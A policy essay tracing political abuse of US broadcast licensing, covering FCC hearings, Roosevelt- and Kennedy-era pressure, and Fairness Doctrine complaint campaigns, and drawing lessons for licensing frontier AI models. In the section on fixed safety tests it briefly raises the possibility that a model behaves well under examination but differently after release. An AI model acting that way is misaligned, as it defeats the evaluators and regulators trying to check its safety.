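# Political Leverage in Broadcast Licensing and Its Lessons for Licensing Frontier AI Models

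## How broadcasters are licensed, and what licensing AI models would mean

In the United States, nobody may run a radio or television station without a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a federal agency with five members. Licenses are temporary, and the FCC may grant one, renew it or approve its sale only after finding that the decision serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a test called the public interest standard that has governed broadcasting since 1927. Because station owners cannot do business without a favorable finding, officials of both parties have been able to use this power to help political friends or press critics. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). AI executives and members of Congress have proposed requiring companies to get federal permission to release the most capable models, and in 2026 the executive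 branch began to control some releases without a licensing law.

### Why radio needed licenses

Congress first required radio licenses in 1912, but the system failed because officials had no power to refuse qualified applicants or set limits on stations. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *NBC v. United States* (1943), a case about network contracts. Broadcasting began in 1921, and by November 1925 almost 600 stations shared 96 channels and another 175 applicants were waiting. The Secretary of Commerce had been making room by limiting stations' power and hours. An appeals court had already held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant because of interference, and in April 1926 an Illinois federal court held that he could not control frequency, power or hours either. In July the acting attorney general agreed, and the next day the Secretary gave up and asked the stations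 to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air before the following February, on whatever frequencies they liked, and the Court wrote that "nobody could be heard."

Congress responded with a stopgap resolution that capped broadcast licenses at ninety days and made every applicant waive any claim to a wavelength (the text appears alongside the U.S. Code's *Radio Act of 1927*). The Radio Act followed in February 1927 and created a five-member Federal Radio Commission that could refuse applicants. The Communications Act of 1934 transferred those powers, little changed, to the new FCC. Licensees may use a channel for a limited time but do not own it.

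Interference explains why somebody had to assign frequencies, but it is much less clear that it explains why the government should judge what stations do with them. The FCC (2026) made the modern version of its case in a public notice of May 28, arguing that the government picks one speaker for a channel, shuts out everyone else and charges nothing for spectrum that sells for billions at auction, so the winner owes the public something in return. Inserra (2026), in *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that land is scarce too and that markets allocate it through property rights. He adds that viewers can now get the same program from cable, streaming or YouTube, none of which needs a broadcast license. I think Inserra has the better argument about scarcity, but Congress has not changed the law, on which the rest of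 the system depends.

### How the FCC is built

Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission* section, the president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent and names one of them chair. Each serves a five-year term and may stay on until a successor takes the oath, though not past the end of the next session of Congress. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commission* entry, one of these overlapping terms normally expires each year, so a new president inherits a predecessor's appointees. Three members make a quorum. The statute does not specify when a president may dismiss a commissioner, an omission that has become very important.

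The section also limits each party to the smallest majority of the commission's "full membership", which is three of five seats. The other party isn't guaranteed any seats, because nothing in the section requires a president to nominate anyone from the opposition. By November 2026 Anna Gomez was the only Democrat left and a second Democratic seat was vacant, according to senators' statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026). Law360's *Cruz Sets Up Confirmation Vote For 3rd FCC Republican* reported that the committee's chairman had scheduled a November 18 vote on a third Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs.

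With three Republicans in place, the president could dismiss Gomez and still have a quorum. *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (2026), by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argues that such a commission would be unlawful. Until 1982 the law allowed "not more than four" members of one party on a commission of seven. Congress then replaced the number with the present formula. Wyden infers that it wanted party balance however many members were serving, so a commission with three sitting members could include only two from one party. The formula's words "full membership" weaken his argument because they most naturally mean the five seats that the law creates, filled or not.

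### Four decisions over a station

The first decision is whether to grant a new license. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for license* section, the FCC must approve an application if it finds that approval would serve the public interest. It must wait at least thirty days after announcing a broadcast application before approving it, and during that time a party in interest may file a petition to deny, which formally asks the FCC to refuse the application. The petition must rest on specific facts, sworn to by someone with personal knowledge of them. If it raises a substantial question of fact, or if the FCC cannot find that approval would serve the public interest, the FCC must hold a hearing, where the applicant normally carries the burden of proof.

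Broadcasters must renew their licenses at least every eight years. Terms were three years until 1981, then five for television and seven for radio until 1996. The U.S. Code requires the FCC to find each time that renewal serves the public interest, under criteria that Congress narrowed in 1996, and it keeps the old license in force while the FCC and the courts decide. A broadcaster whose renewal is contested therefore stays on the air but faces legal fees and uncertainty. FCC rules also let the agency order a station to apply for renewal early. But the law bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than thirty days before the license expires, so under the Code's plain wording, a station ordered to apply years early could wait years for approval.

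The FCC must also approve the sale of a station. Section 310(d) of the U.S. Code covers any transfer of a license and any change in control of a company that holds one, so it applies to the merger of a whole media group even if stations are a small part of it. The FCC must treat the buyer like a new applicant and may not consider whether someone else would make a better owner. The subsection sets no deadline for the FCC's decision, and it gives the buyer nothing like the protection a renewal applicant has, since the buyer cannot take over while the FCC deliberates.

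Revocation, taking a license away in mid-term, is the hardest of the four for the government. The U.S. Code's *Administrative sanctions* section lists the grounds, which include false statements, willful or repeated violations and refusing airtime to federal candidates. The FCC must order the licensee to show cause, allow at least thirty days for an answer (less only where life or property is at risk) and carry the burden of proof. The loosest ground allows revocation over any condition that would have justified refusing the original application, which lets the FCC apply the public interest standard again.

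An owner thus has a strong legal position between renewals if it asks the regulator for nothing, but a weak one if it has a deal pending.

### The public interest and the ban on censorship

Inserra points out that Congress never precisely defined the public interest. In 1943 the networks argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the phrase was too vague to be a lawful delegation of power. The justices disagreed, calling it as concrete as such a complicated field allowed. They also held that the FCC was more than a "traffic officer" keeping signals apart, since Congress had given it the burden of "determining the composition of that traffic".

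The rules in that case show that the FCC could use station licenses to change how the networks did business. NBC and CBS had contracts that stopped their affiliated stations from carrying another network's programs. When the smaller Mutual network won exclusive rights to the 1939 World Series, those contracts kept the games from thousands of listeners. The FCC responded by announcing that it would not license any station that had signed such a contract.

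However, section 326 of the U.S. Code denies the FCC "the power of censorship" over broadcasts and forbids any regulation or condition that would "interfere with the right of free speech". A historical note in the U.S. Code (1994) traces the ban to section 29 of the Radio Act of 1927, so Congress enacted both it and the open-ended standard together. The FCC cannot censor a station's programs, but it has to decide whether the station serves its public, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without looking at the programs.

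The FCC resolved the tension in its own favor in the May notice. Quoting a 1983 appeals court decision, it claimed the power to license "on the basis of program service", and it mentioned section 326 only in a footnote, as an example of the limits on its authority. It also listed possible consequences for a station that fails the standard, including fines, short renewals, early renewal and a hearing. *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that ABC filed early renewal applications for its eight stations that same day, on the FCC's order.

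Two critics of the FCC disagree about what the law now permits. In *The FCC Lacks Authority to Punish Broadcasters for Their Viewpoints*, the law professor Speta argues that the agency cannot penalize broadcasters for their opinions. He cites the 1943 decision, in which the justices wrote that Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, and he argues that the First Amendment would forbid such penalties anyway. He concedes that the Supreme Court, in its later *Pacifica* decision on indecent broadcasts, read section 326 narrowly, as banning only prior restraint, meaning government bars on expression before publication. Inserra thinks the courts have in fact let the FCC override broadcasters' rights, and wants them to stop.

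Speta is right in principle to distinguish judging a station's service from punishing its viewpoint. But an official who dislikes a station's politics can describe the same complaint as a failure to serve the local community, and the standard is loose enough to allow either description.

### What licensing a frontier model could mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, uses nearly the same definition, calls it a moving benchmark, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Because the benchmark moves, Congress must either set a statutory threshold that will soon be out of date or let an agency keep revising it.

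The reason for control also differs from radio's. AI models don't interfere with each other as radio signals do, so the case for licensing them rests on danger. The think tank cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which lists misuse in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, malfunctions that include a loss of human control, and harm across society such as mass job losses. There is a strong case for acting before release, because fines and lawsuits would come too late. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous as soon as malicious users get it, and if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

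"Licensing" covers several different powers, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because people have different ones in mind.

| Control | What the developer must do | What officials can do | Closest broadcast counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Report that the model exists and who built it | Keep a record and penalize silence | The 1912 radio license, which officials could not refuse to a qualified applicant |
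| Testing before release | Let evaluators examine the model first | Learn the results, without a power to forbid release | No close one |
| Approval before release | Wait for a yes | Refuse, delay or attach conditions | First grant of a station license |
| Recall | Withdraw or restrict a model already in use | Order the withdrawal | Revocation |

In practice, testing with no deadline works as an approval requirement if the developer is afraid to release a model before the testers finish. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's nominally voluntary arrangements of 2026 became de facto licensing, meaning control that works like a license requirement although no law creates one.

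The standard for approval can also be broad or narrow. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, recalls in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo needed FCC certification because it gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet technical criteria for that signal, whereas a television station has to serve the public interest, a broader standard that gives officials far more room to find fault.

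Wheeler opposes licensing AI. He argues that anyone can freely modify open-source models, and he expects a "pirate AI" to resemble the pirate radio station his agency found running from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic. His objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies at the frontier, but it gets stronger as open models improve.

People compare broadcast and AI licensing mainly because both make private companies depend on timely government approval. A broadcaster with a pending merger and a developer with a finished model both lose money while they wait, and a competitor may be moving ahead. An official can harm either company by delaying a decision, which leaves no refusal for a court to review. The pressure could be greater in AI because a developer that releases several models a year would need approval several times a year, while a station faces renewal about once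 every eight years.

### Two dangers, and when a safeguard has held

Partisan leverage is the use of a licensing power to win political favor or punish critics. Inserra finds it under Kennedy and Nixon and in the FCC's recent treatment of CBS and ABC. He also counts the programming commitments that a Democratic-led FCC extracted in the 2010–2011 Comcast-NBC Universal merger. The Center for American Progress imagines an AI case in which a president secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. This hypothetical works equally well with the parties reversed.

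Regulatory capture is the opposite danger, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. In his Brookings essay, Wheeler writes that broadcasters' obligations were eroded until spectrum licenses mainly protected the businesses that held them. Licenses keep competitors out, which is one reason to scrutinize an industry leader's request for licensing, such as the one OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made when he urged Congress to create a licensing agency for AI above a certain level of capability. Each danger can make the other worse, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill has reason to offer them favors, and an official who can shut out the company's rivals has something to offer in return.

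Congress and the courts built safeguards against both, and most of them look sound on paper. Here, a safeguard counts as having held only if an official who wanted the opposite result tested it and failed to get that result. The fact that a power has long gone unused is weak evidence that a safeguard held. Speta notes that the FCC's policy against "news distortion" has never led to a revocation, but the law may have restrained the FCC, no chairman may have tried, or the threat alone may have been enough.

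Inserra recounts a 2004 case in which the distinction matters. Sinclair Broadcasting planned to air a documentary critical of John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, and Democratic lawmakers and some commissioners pressed the FCC to investigate. The chairman, Michael Powell, refused on First Amendment grounds to block the program. Nothing suggests that he wanted to block it, so his refusal is weak evidence about what would restrain a chairman who did. The FCC could still have investigated after a broadcast, and Sinclair never aired the full film.

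A court can also uphold the law too late to help a company, for example by ruling in its favor two years after its merger collapsed or after its model became obsolete.

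## Vague criteria: who got licenses, and why auctions replaced hearings

The Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, had too many stations and a law that did not say how to choose among them. In its annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1928) concluded that the public interest test for broadcasters was comparative, so a station that gave decent service could still lose its place to one that gave more. In May 1928 it ordered a long list of stations to show why they deserved renewal. It refused to draw up charges first because the burden of proof was on the applicant. Congress had just capped broadcast licenses at three months, so a station that passed would soon have to apply again.

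### Socialists, a goat-gland surgeon and a preacher

WEVD in New York was on the list. The station was named for Eugene V. Debs, who had run for president as a Socialist, and a fund in his memory ran it. The commission found the complaints against WEVD unjustified and renewed its license in August 1928. It promised not to "draw the line" against any station that was the mouthpiece of a substantial political or religious minority, but added that such a station must operate "with due regard for the opinions of others". The commission had derived this requirement, which was not in the Radio Act, from the act's public interest standard, and officials would judge whether WEVD met it.

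Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* reports that in 1929 the commission accused WEVD of being "the mouthpiece of the Socialist Party" and also warned WCFL, a Chicago labor station, and that both then softened their politics. The commission had used the same phrase in the 1928 report while defending its decision to renew WEVD, so it was not always an accusation. Still, Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1931) reported that the commission had to overrule its own hearing examiner to renew the license that year, and that two commissioners dissented. WEVD never lost its license, but it had to defend it at least three times in four years.

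John Brinkley did lose his license. He owned KFKB in Milford, Kansas, and used it to sell an operation in which he transplanted goat glands into aging men for up to $1,500. According to Ray (1990), in *FCC*, a history by a former chief of the agency's complaints division, he lost the station over the medical advice he broadcast, not the operation. Three times a day he read out letters from listeners he had never met, diagnosed them and prescribed remedies by number. Only druggists in his own association knew what the numbers meant, and they paid him a dollar for each sale. The commission refused renewal in 1930, finding that the station served only Brinkley's interest and that his prescriptions endangered public health. A federal appeals court agreed the next year.

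Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, had a stronger claim that his broadcasts were political speech. On KGEF he attacked the Catholic Church, judges, prosecutors and police chiefs, several of whom lost their jobs. He once announced that he would expose an unnamed man unless someone contributed $100, and several people paid. In 1931 the commission refused to renew the license, calling the broadcasts "sensational rather than instructive". The appeals court upheld the refusal, partly because Shuler had offended religious listeners and inspired "political distrust and civic discord". Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* reprints both cases as landmarks. Ray thinks a later FCC would have left Shuler alone, since such a vague standard would let a majority of commissioners silence anything that offended them.

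Brinkley's broadcasts could have killed people, and a narrow rule against prescribing medicine to strangers would have stopped them without affecting Shuler. The public interest standard covered both men, and the case against Brinkley, a dangerous quack, helped establish the power that the commission then used against Shuler, a preacher who attacked public officials.

The standard could also hide which reason had decided a case. A broadcasting historian writing for the Cato Institute in 2026 lists groups that lost under it, including the Kansas City American, a black-owned newspaper whose application failed in 1930 because the commission wanted stations that served the "general population". He also cites two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, which broadcast to Polish and German listeners and lost their frequency to WJKS, whose English programs promoted loyalty and citizenship. But WJKS was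 in Indiana, and a 1928 law required the commission to spread licenses among the states by population, which worked against Chicago. NAB Reports recorded that the examiner had recommended against WJKS and that an appeals court called the switch "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1933. The quota alone could justify the result, so the commission never had to show that the stations' languages made no difference.

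### The Roosevelt years

License terms were still short when Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, and the FCC at first renewed some licenses for only six months. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026), which draws on the historian David Beito, recounts that the broadcasters' trade association greeted the inauguration by announcing that its members would carry any Roosevelt speech "at a moment's notice", though nobody had ordered them to. The pledge may have reflected the banking crisis and the size of the audience as much as fear, and the motives can't be separated now. But a station owner whose license always came up for renewal within months had reason to make such an offer.

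Roosevelt also intervened in particular cases, if Ray's informants are right. A man who was in the room told Ray that the president telephoned the FCC's chairman, Anning Prall, and asked him to see that the publisher of the *St. Louis Star-Times* got a radio station. The FCC granted the application in 1936 and an appeals court affirmed the decision, with no mention of the call in the proceedings. The *Star-Times* might have won without the call, but a losing party had no way to find out.

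In a second case, Loyola University's WWL in New Orleans and KWKH in Shreveport shared a frequency, and each wanted all of it. An examiner chose WWL. Two Democratic senators then complained to Roosevelt that Senator Huey Long, a potential rival of the president, was using WWL for his speeches, and the commission reversed the decision under pressure from Roosevelt. WWL's Jesuit operators told Long to go elsewhere and appealed to James Farley, Roosevelt's campaign manager. The commission reversed itself again. Ray's named source on the hearing is a lawyer for WWL, so the story calls for some caution. Still, each of the three outcomes would have been lawful under the public interest standard.

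Newspaper publishers had particular reason to worry, because most opposed Roosevelt and many owned stations. In March 1941 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether newspapers should hold licenses at all, and put their applications for FM stations on hold. It closed the inquiry in January 1944 without adopting a rule. The concern about one owner controlling a town's news was legitimate, and the FCC returned to it for decades. But for almost three years, publishers who criticized the administration did not know whether they could keep or expand their stations.

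Lyndon Johnson's fortune shows how the same standard could reward a politician. In 1943, while Johnson was a Texas congressman, his wife bought a weak Austin radio station for $17,500, and the FCC soon gave it a better frequency and full-time hours. In 1952 Johnson, by then a senator, sought Austin's only commercial television channel in the VHF band, the band that most sets could receive. Nobody filed against him, so the FCC broke no rule by granting his application. Ray attributes the lack of rival applicants to Johnson's political weight, though he credits the networks' favors more than the FCC's for the family's wealth. The family sold the television station for $9 million in 1973.

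### How a comparative hearing could come out either way

When several applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC held a comparative hearing to choose among them. Winning a hearing became very valuable in 1952, when the agency ended a four-year freeze on new television licenses. Ray lists six criteria for these hearings. The table uses invented scores out of ten to show how they might apply to two applicants.

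| Criterion | Applicant A, an out-of-town chain | Applicant B, local newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Local ownership | 2 | 9 |
| Owners who will manage the station themselves | 2 | 9 |
| Diversification of media control | 3 | 9 |
| Past performance | 8 | 4 |
| Proposed programming | 8 | 6 |
| Broadcast experience | 9 | 3 |
| **Total, all criteria equal** | **32** | **40** |
| **Total, last three counted double** | **57** | **53** |

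If the criteria count equally, B wins 40 to 32. If the last three count *w* times as much as the first three, A scores 7 + 25*w* and B scores 27 + 13*w*, so A wins whenever *w* is above 5/3. The FCC of the 1950s published no weights, and it could also adjust the scores, since judging programming promises is largely a matter of taste. A commissioner who preferred A could vote for it and state only true facts about both applicants.

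In Madison, Wisconsin, the examiner chose the *Capital Times*, whose publisher opposed President Eisenhower and Senator Joseph McCarthy. The FCC overruled him because the publisher already owned a newspaper and a radio station in town. But the winner, Radio Wisconsin, had eleven other stations in the region, and its largest stockholder controlled four newspapers. In 1956 the FCC gave Miami's Channel 7 to a company whose two main owners each controlled one of the city's daily newspapers. Three local rivals owned no media, but this time the FCC gave more weight to experience.

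Commissioners often voted first and left the reasons to a staff office. Ray recalls the office's chief saying that when he asked for the commission's reasons, he was told, "Lonnie, you'll think of some." After the FCC voted for one applicant in Jacksonville, Florida, the office wrote a hundred-page opinion supporting the choice. The commission then switched to a rival, and the office wrote an equally long opinion supporting that applicant.

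### Did awards follow party?

Insiders from the period thought politics influenced who got licenses. Ray reports that Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, or his aides would phone commissioners to recommend applicants. An FCC staff executive told Ray that politics naturally intruded after Republicans had been out of power for twenty years.

The statistical evidence is thin. Most of it is a tally that Ray relays from Bernard Schwartz, a law professor who investigated the FCC for a House subcommittee. Schwartz examined about sixty contested television cases decided by 1959 and blamed "whim and caprice" for the outcomes. He counted eight outspokenly Republican newspapers that received television licenses under Eisenhower and ten Democratic ones that the FCC turned down. No important paper that had backed Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's opponent, won a contested case, and Republican papers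 lost only to more powerful Republican interests.

That pattern is striking, but it covers only eighteen newspapers, and Schwartz had to decide which papers were outspoken, which were important and which Republicans were more powerful. The tally also doesn't separate politics from the ownership rule, since some of the Democratic losers, such as the McClatchy papers in Sacramento, did have large local holdings. A better test would code every applicant in every case for party, media holdings and the examiner's recommendation, then check whether party predicted when the commission overruled its examiners. Ray describes three reversals that favored Republican applicants, in Madison, Boston and Petersburg, Virginia, but he chose those cases because they looked bad. For the Roosevelt and Truman years he offers stories but no tally.

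### Miami's Channel 10

The Channel 10 contest, which began in 1953, is much better documented because money changed hands. Four companies applied, including WKAT, a local radio station that the examiner recommended, and Public Service Television, a subsidiary of National Airlines. In February 1957 the FCC rejected the examiner's recommendation and gave the channel to Public Service Television. Its opinion justified the choice by the usual criteria.

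One of the votes came from Richard Mack, a Florida Democrat whom Eisenhower had appointed. Mack's friend Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer, had been working on National's behalf. Early in 1958 Schwartz, then chief counsel to the House subcommittee, accused Mack of selling his vote for $2,650 and called Whiteside a "fixer" (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1958). Mack resigned in March. Prosecutors charged both men, but the trial ended in 1959 with a hung jury, and neither was convicted.

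Schwartz had already left, along with the subcommittee's first chairman, after a quarrel over how to run the investigation. Oren Harris, an Arkansas Democrat, took over. Ray's book reports that Harris had himself acquired an interest in a broadcasting company while overseeing the FCC. According to *Regulating the Regulators*, two commissioners and a White House aide still lost their jobs as a result of the inquiry, and new rules followed on ex parte contacts, meaning private communications with a decision-maker about a pending case.

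Undoing the award took far longer. The appeals court sent the case back, and a new hearing found that WKAT and North Dade Video, another of the losing applicants, had also tried to reach commissioners privately. *South Florida Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, a D.C. Circuit decision, records that only L. B. Wilson, Inc. of the original four "survived as a qualified applicant". The D.C. Circuit settled the main appeal in *WKAT, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* in July 1961, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it that October. Wilson went on the air on November 20. The FCC then made it apply again against three new rivals and confirmed its license in July 1964, eleven years after the contest began. National's subsidiary had kept the station for more than four of those years.

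Investigators found the payments by looking into Mack's finances. The hearing record could not have exposed them, because an honest commission could also have chosen National. If Mack had favored the airline out of party loyalty or friendship, with no money involved, the award would probably have stood.

### Coase, lotteries and auctions

In 1959, while the scandals were still unfolding, the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the government sell the channels. *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff*, a Technology Policy Institute piece by the former FCC lawyer Jon Nuechterlein, traces Inserra's reply to the scarcity argument back to Coase. Coase argued that stations had drowned each other out in 1926 because nobody had enforceable rights to a frequency, much as farmers would ruin a field if anyone could plant in it. If the law defined each owner's rights and let owners trade them,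 channels would tend to go to whoever could make the most of them, and officials wouldn't need to judge anybody's programs.

Congress took thirty-four years to act on the idea. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, Hazlett writes that academics, budget officials and even the two commissions had called for an end to free awards. He argues that free licenses cost the Treasury billions and encouraged rent-seeking, in which applicants spend money on winning official favor instead of on anything useful.

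Congress tried lotteries first, in 1981. Bribing a commissioner can't affect a random draw, but the lotteries still gave away something valuable, so speculators flooded the FCC with cellular applications, and many winners resold their licenses. In 1993 Congress authorized auctions for other kinds of license, but not for broadcast licenses, and the FCC held its first auction on July 25, 1994.

In the comparative hearing for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, Susan Bechtel faced rivals who earned credit for promising that the owners would run the station themselves, the second criterion in the table. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that preference as arbitrary. After twenty-eight years of using it, the FCC had no evidence that owner-managers served listeners better, and a winner could sell the station after a year. The FCC froze its pending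 comparative hearings, and in 1997 Congress ended them for new commercial stations and required auctions instead. Nuechterlein overlooks this change when he describes broadcasting as excluded from auctions.

The court could strike down the preference because the FCC had made it specific enough to check against evidence. The public interest standard is too vague to check that way, and it has survived since 1927.

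### What the auctions left alone

Auctions took away commissioners' power to choose among rivals for a new commercial license. The highest bid is easy to verify, so a commissioner can't give the license to a friend who bid less. Auctions also raised nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars, by the Cato historian's figure, though most of it came from wireless carriers.

But by 1997 the most valuable television channels already had owners, who kept their licenses without bidding and remained subject to the public interest standard. Even an auction winner must convince the FCC that it is qualified. Political leverage over broadcasters now comes mainly from renewals and sales, which don't go through auctions.

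The Cato historian wants to finish Coase's project by selling the spectrum outright, so that stations would have no license to renew. That would remove the threat to renewals, though large mergers would still need government antitrust clearance. Nuechterlein suggests a smaller change. He would have Congress replace the open standard with clear duties that ignore viewpoint, such as a set number of hours of local programming each week. An official can count hours without judging the programs. This approach gives up some control over quality, since a station could fill the hours with bad local programs.

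### Which safety judgments could become fixed tests

Auctions would not suit frontier AI licensing, because the size of a company's bid doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. The reform is still useful as an example of officials setting a rule before they know which company it will help or hurt.

Some safety requirements could work that way. A law could require a developer to report a model's existence, meet a published security standard for storing its weights, give evaluators access for a fixed number of days and disclose serious incidents by a deadline. It could also set pass marks for specific dangerous abilities, such as the share of a standard set of software flaws that a model can exploit unaided. Choosing the pass mark is a political decision, but the same mark would apply to a president's friends and critics. Each test should have its own pass mark. Combining the results into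 an overall safety score would bring back the problem in the table, because whoever chose how much each test counted could decide which models passed.

Other judgments can't be reduced to fixed tests, such as whether a model that behaves well under examination will behave the same after release, whether its safeguards will survive attacks that nobody has tried, or how much medical benefit would justify a small added risk of a biological attack. A fixed list will also omit any danger that nobody foresaw. These limits are the best argument for leaving a licensing body some discretion. Brinkley's medical program was a new kind of harm in the 1920s, and a commission confined to a checklist about frequencies and transmitter power would have had to renew his license.

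Fixed tests for AI also have a problem that counting hours of local programming does not. Developers can train a model to pass published questions, but if the questions are secret, a rejected company cannot easily tell whether its competitor took the same test. Officials could publish the method and pass mark in advance and release the questions to the company and a court only after the decision. Someone would still have to write new questions for the next model, with some of the freedom the commissioners had when they weighed experience against local ownership.

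## Complaints as a weapon: the Fairness Doctrine

Station owners who already held a license had little to fear from comparative hearings or, later, auctions. But they had to renew the license every few years, and the FCC could weigh complaints against the station each time. From 1949 to 1987, the FCC's Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. This gave listeners grounds to complain whenever a station broadcast a strong opinion, and both Democrats and Republicans learned to organize these complaints.

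### Two duties and a right of reply

The Fairness Doctrine required stations to give adequate time to public issues and to reflect opposing views fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court traced both duties to 1929 in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), which settled whether the doctrine was constitutional. For most of the 1940s, the FCC forbade owners to editorialize at all. As Samples and Matzko recount in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (2020), owners responded by avoiding opinion altogether, and in 1949 the FCC let them editorialize again if they also aired other views.

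Stations had considerable discretion under the general doctrine. *Fairness Doctrine*, a file from the White House telecommunications office, notes that opposing views didn't have to appear in the same program or get equal time. The station could usually choose who would present them.

The personal attack rule was much stricter. If someone on the air attacked the "honesty, character, integrity or like personal qualities" of an identified person or group while discussing a controversial issue, the station had one week to notify the target, send a tape, script or summary, and offer time to reply. The target chose who would deliver the reply. Newscasts and news interviews were exempt, as were candidates' attacks on one another. The FCC applied the rule case by case from the early 1960s and adopted it as a formal regulation in 1967. From 1963, stations also had to air replies free if nobody would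 pay for them.

There were real abuses to correct. In 1955 WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, cut away from an NBC interview with Thurgood Marshall about school desegregation and blamed cable trouble in an on-screen slide. *How Conservative Talk Radio Came to Dominate the Airwaves*, from the public radio program On the Media, reports that black residents, about 40 percent of the area's population, could not even buy time on the station. The FCC had shown no sign of acting against WLBT on its own. The United Church of Christ and the local NAACP challenged the license and eventually won in federal court, establishing that members of the public could bring such challenges.

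### The path of a complaint

A listener noted the date and content of a program, wrote to the station and demanded time to reply. If the station refused, the listener wrote to the FCC. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) describe in *Chilling the Internet?* how the FCC asked the station to answer the complaint, which meant finding recordings, listing other programs on the same subject and often hiring a lawyer, and could then order it to give free time. The FCC could also impose a stronger sanction by refusing to renew the station's license, and Samples and Matzko report that in 1963 it signaled that it would consider fairness complaints at renewal.

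A fairness complaint could begin with an ordinary letter, while a petition to deny required sworn facts. In 1969 the FCC confirmed that complainants carried the burden of proof and had to make a plausible case before the agency would consider the matter, but stations still had to deal with letters sent directly to them.

Small stations were the most exposed. WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, charged $7.50 for 15 minutes of airtime. If each demand for a reply cost the station a hypothetical $30 in staff time and legal advice, and the reply filled another slot it could have sold for $7.50, each demand would cost $37.50 in total. If a share *q* of programs drew a demand, the station would earn an average of 7.50 − 37.50*q* dollars per program.

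| Programs that draw a demand | Station's income per program |
|---|---|
| None | $7.50 |
| 1 in 25 | $6.00 |
| 1 in 5 | $0 |
| All | −$30.00 |

If the free slot were the only cost, a demand after every program would only cancel out the income, but the paperwork makes the program lose money. A station that could sell the slot to a music sponsor for $6 would do better to drop the commentator long before the program lost money, once more than one program in twenty-five drew a demand. These figures leave out the risk to the license. If one complaint raised the chance of losing a $100,000 station by one in ten thousand, it would cost the owner another $10 in expected value, more than the program brought in.

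In the 1960s, complainants' main expense was listening to broadcasts, which AI has made cheap. A group could now have a model transcribe every broadcast in the country and draft the complaint letters. AI developers would be even easier targets than broadcasters if Congress required their models to be politically balanced, as the 2025 order against "woke AI" already does for models that federal agencies buy. A critic could ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon and submit only the worst answers. A licensing body could protect developers by requiring sworn evidence and ignoring unproved complaints when it decides whether to license their next model.

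### The campaign against conservative radio

In the 1950s the networks shifted their attention to television, and independent radio stations that needed money sold airtime to conservative preachers and businessmen. Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher from New Jersey, was on two stations in 1957 and more than 475 in 1964, when he had an estimated 20 million listeners a week, according to an essay by the historian Paul Matzko for the Cato Institute. McIntire and others attacked President Kennedy's trade with Communist countries and his 1963 treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear tests.

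In 1961 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, asked Walter, Roy and Victor Reuther, the brothers who led the United Automobile Workers, for ideas about how to respond. Their reply, which became known as the Reuther Memorandum, recommended tax audits of conservative broadcasters, to frighten off their donors, and use of the Fairness Doctrine against the stations that carried them. Robert Kennedy's office then gave the Internal Revenue Service a list of eighteen groups to check, and several programs lost their tax exemption. In August 1963 an Oval Office recorder caught the president saying that the FCC "ought to be able to do something about Life Line", one of the largest conservative programs.

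That year Kennedy also put E. William Henry in charge of the FCC and let him know that he wanted stations "kept fair". Within two months Henry issued the notice about fairness complaints. Meanwhile the White House and the Democratic National Committee (DNC) secretly financed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which demanded free time from stations that aired attacks on the treaty. When a small station in Cullman, Alabama, offered to sell the committee a slot instead, the FCC used the dispute to establish the rule on free replies, which made the committee's letters expensive for stations.

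The DNC used the same method in the 1964 election. It paid people to monitor right-wing programs and handed out a kit explaining how to demand airtime. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reconstructed the campaign in a 1975 book and counted 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an assistant commerce secretary under Kennedy, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided it was too expensive to continue. Wayne Phillips, who ran the 1964 operation, reported to the party that inhibiting the broadcasters mattered more than the free time.

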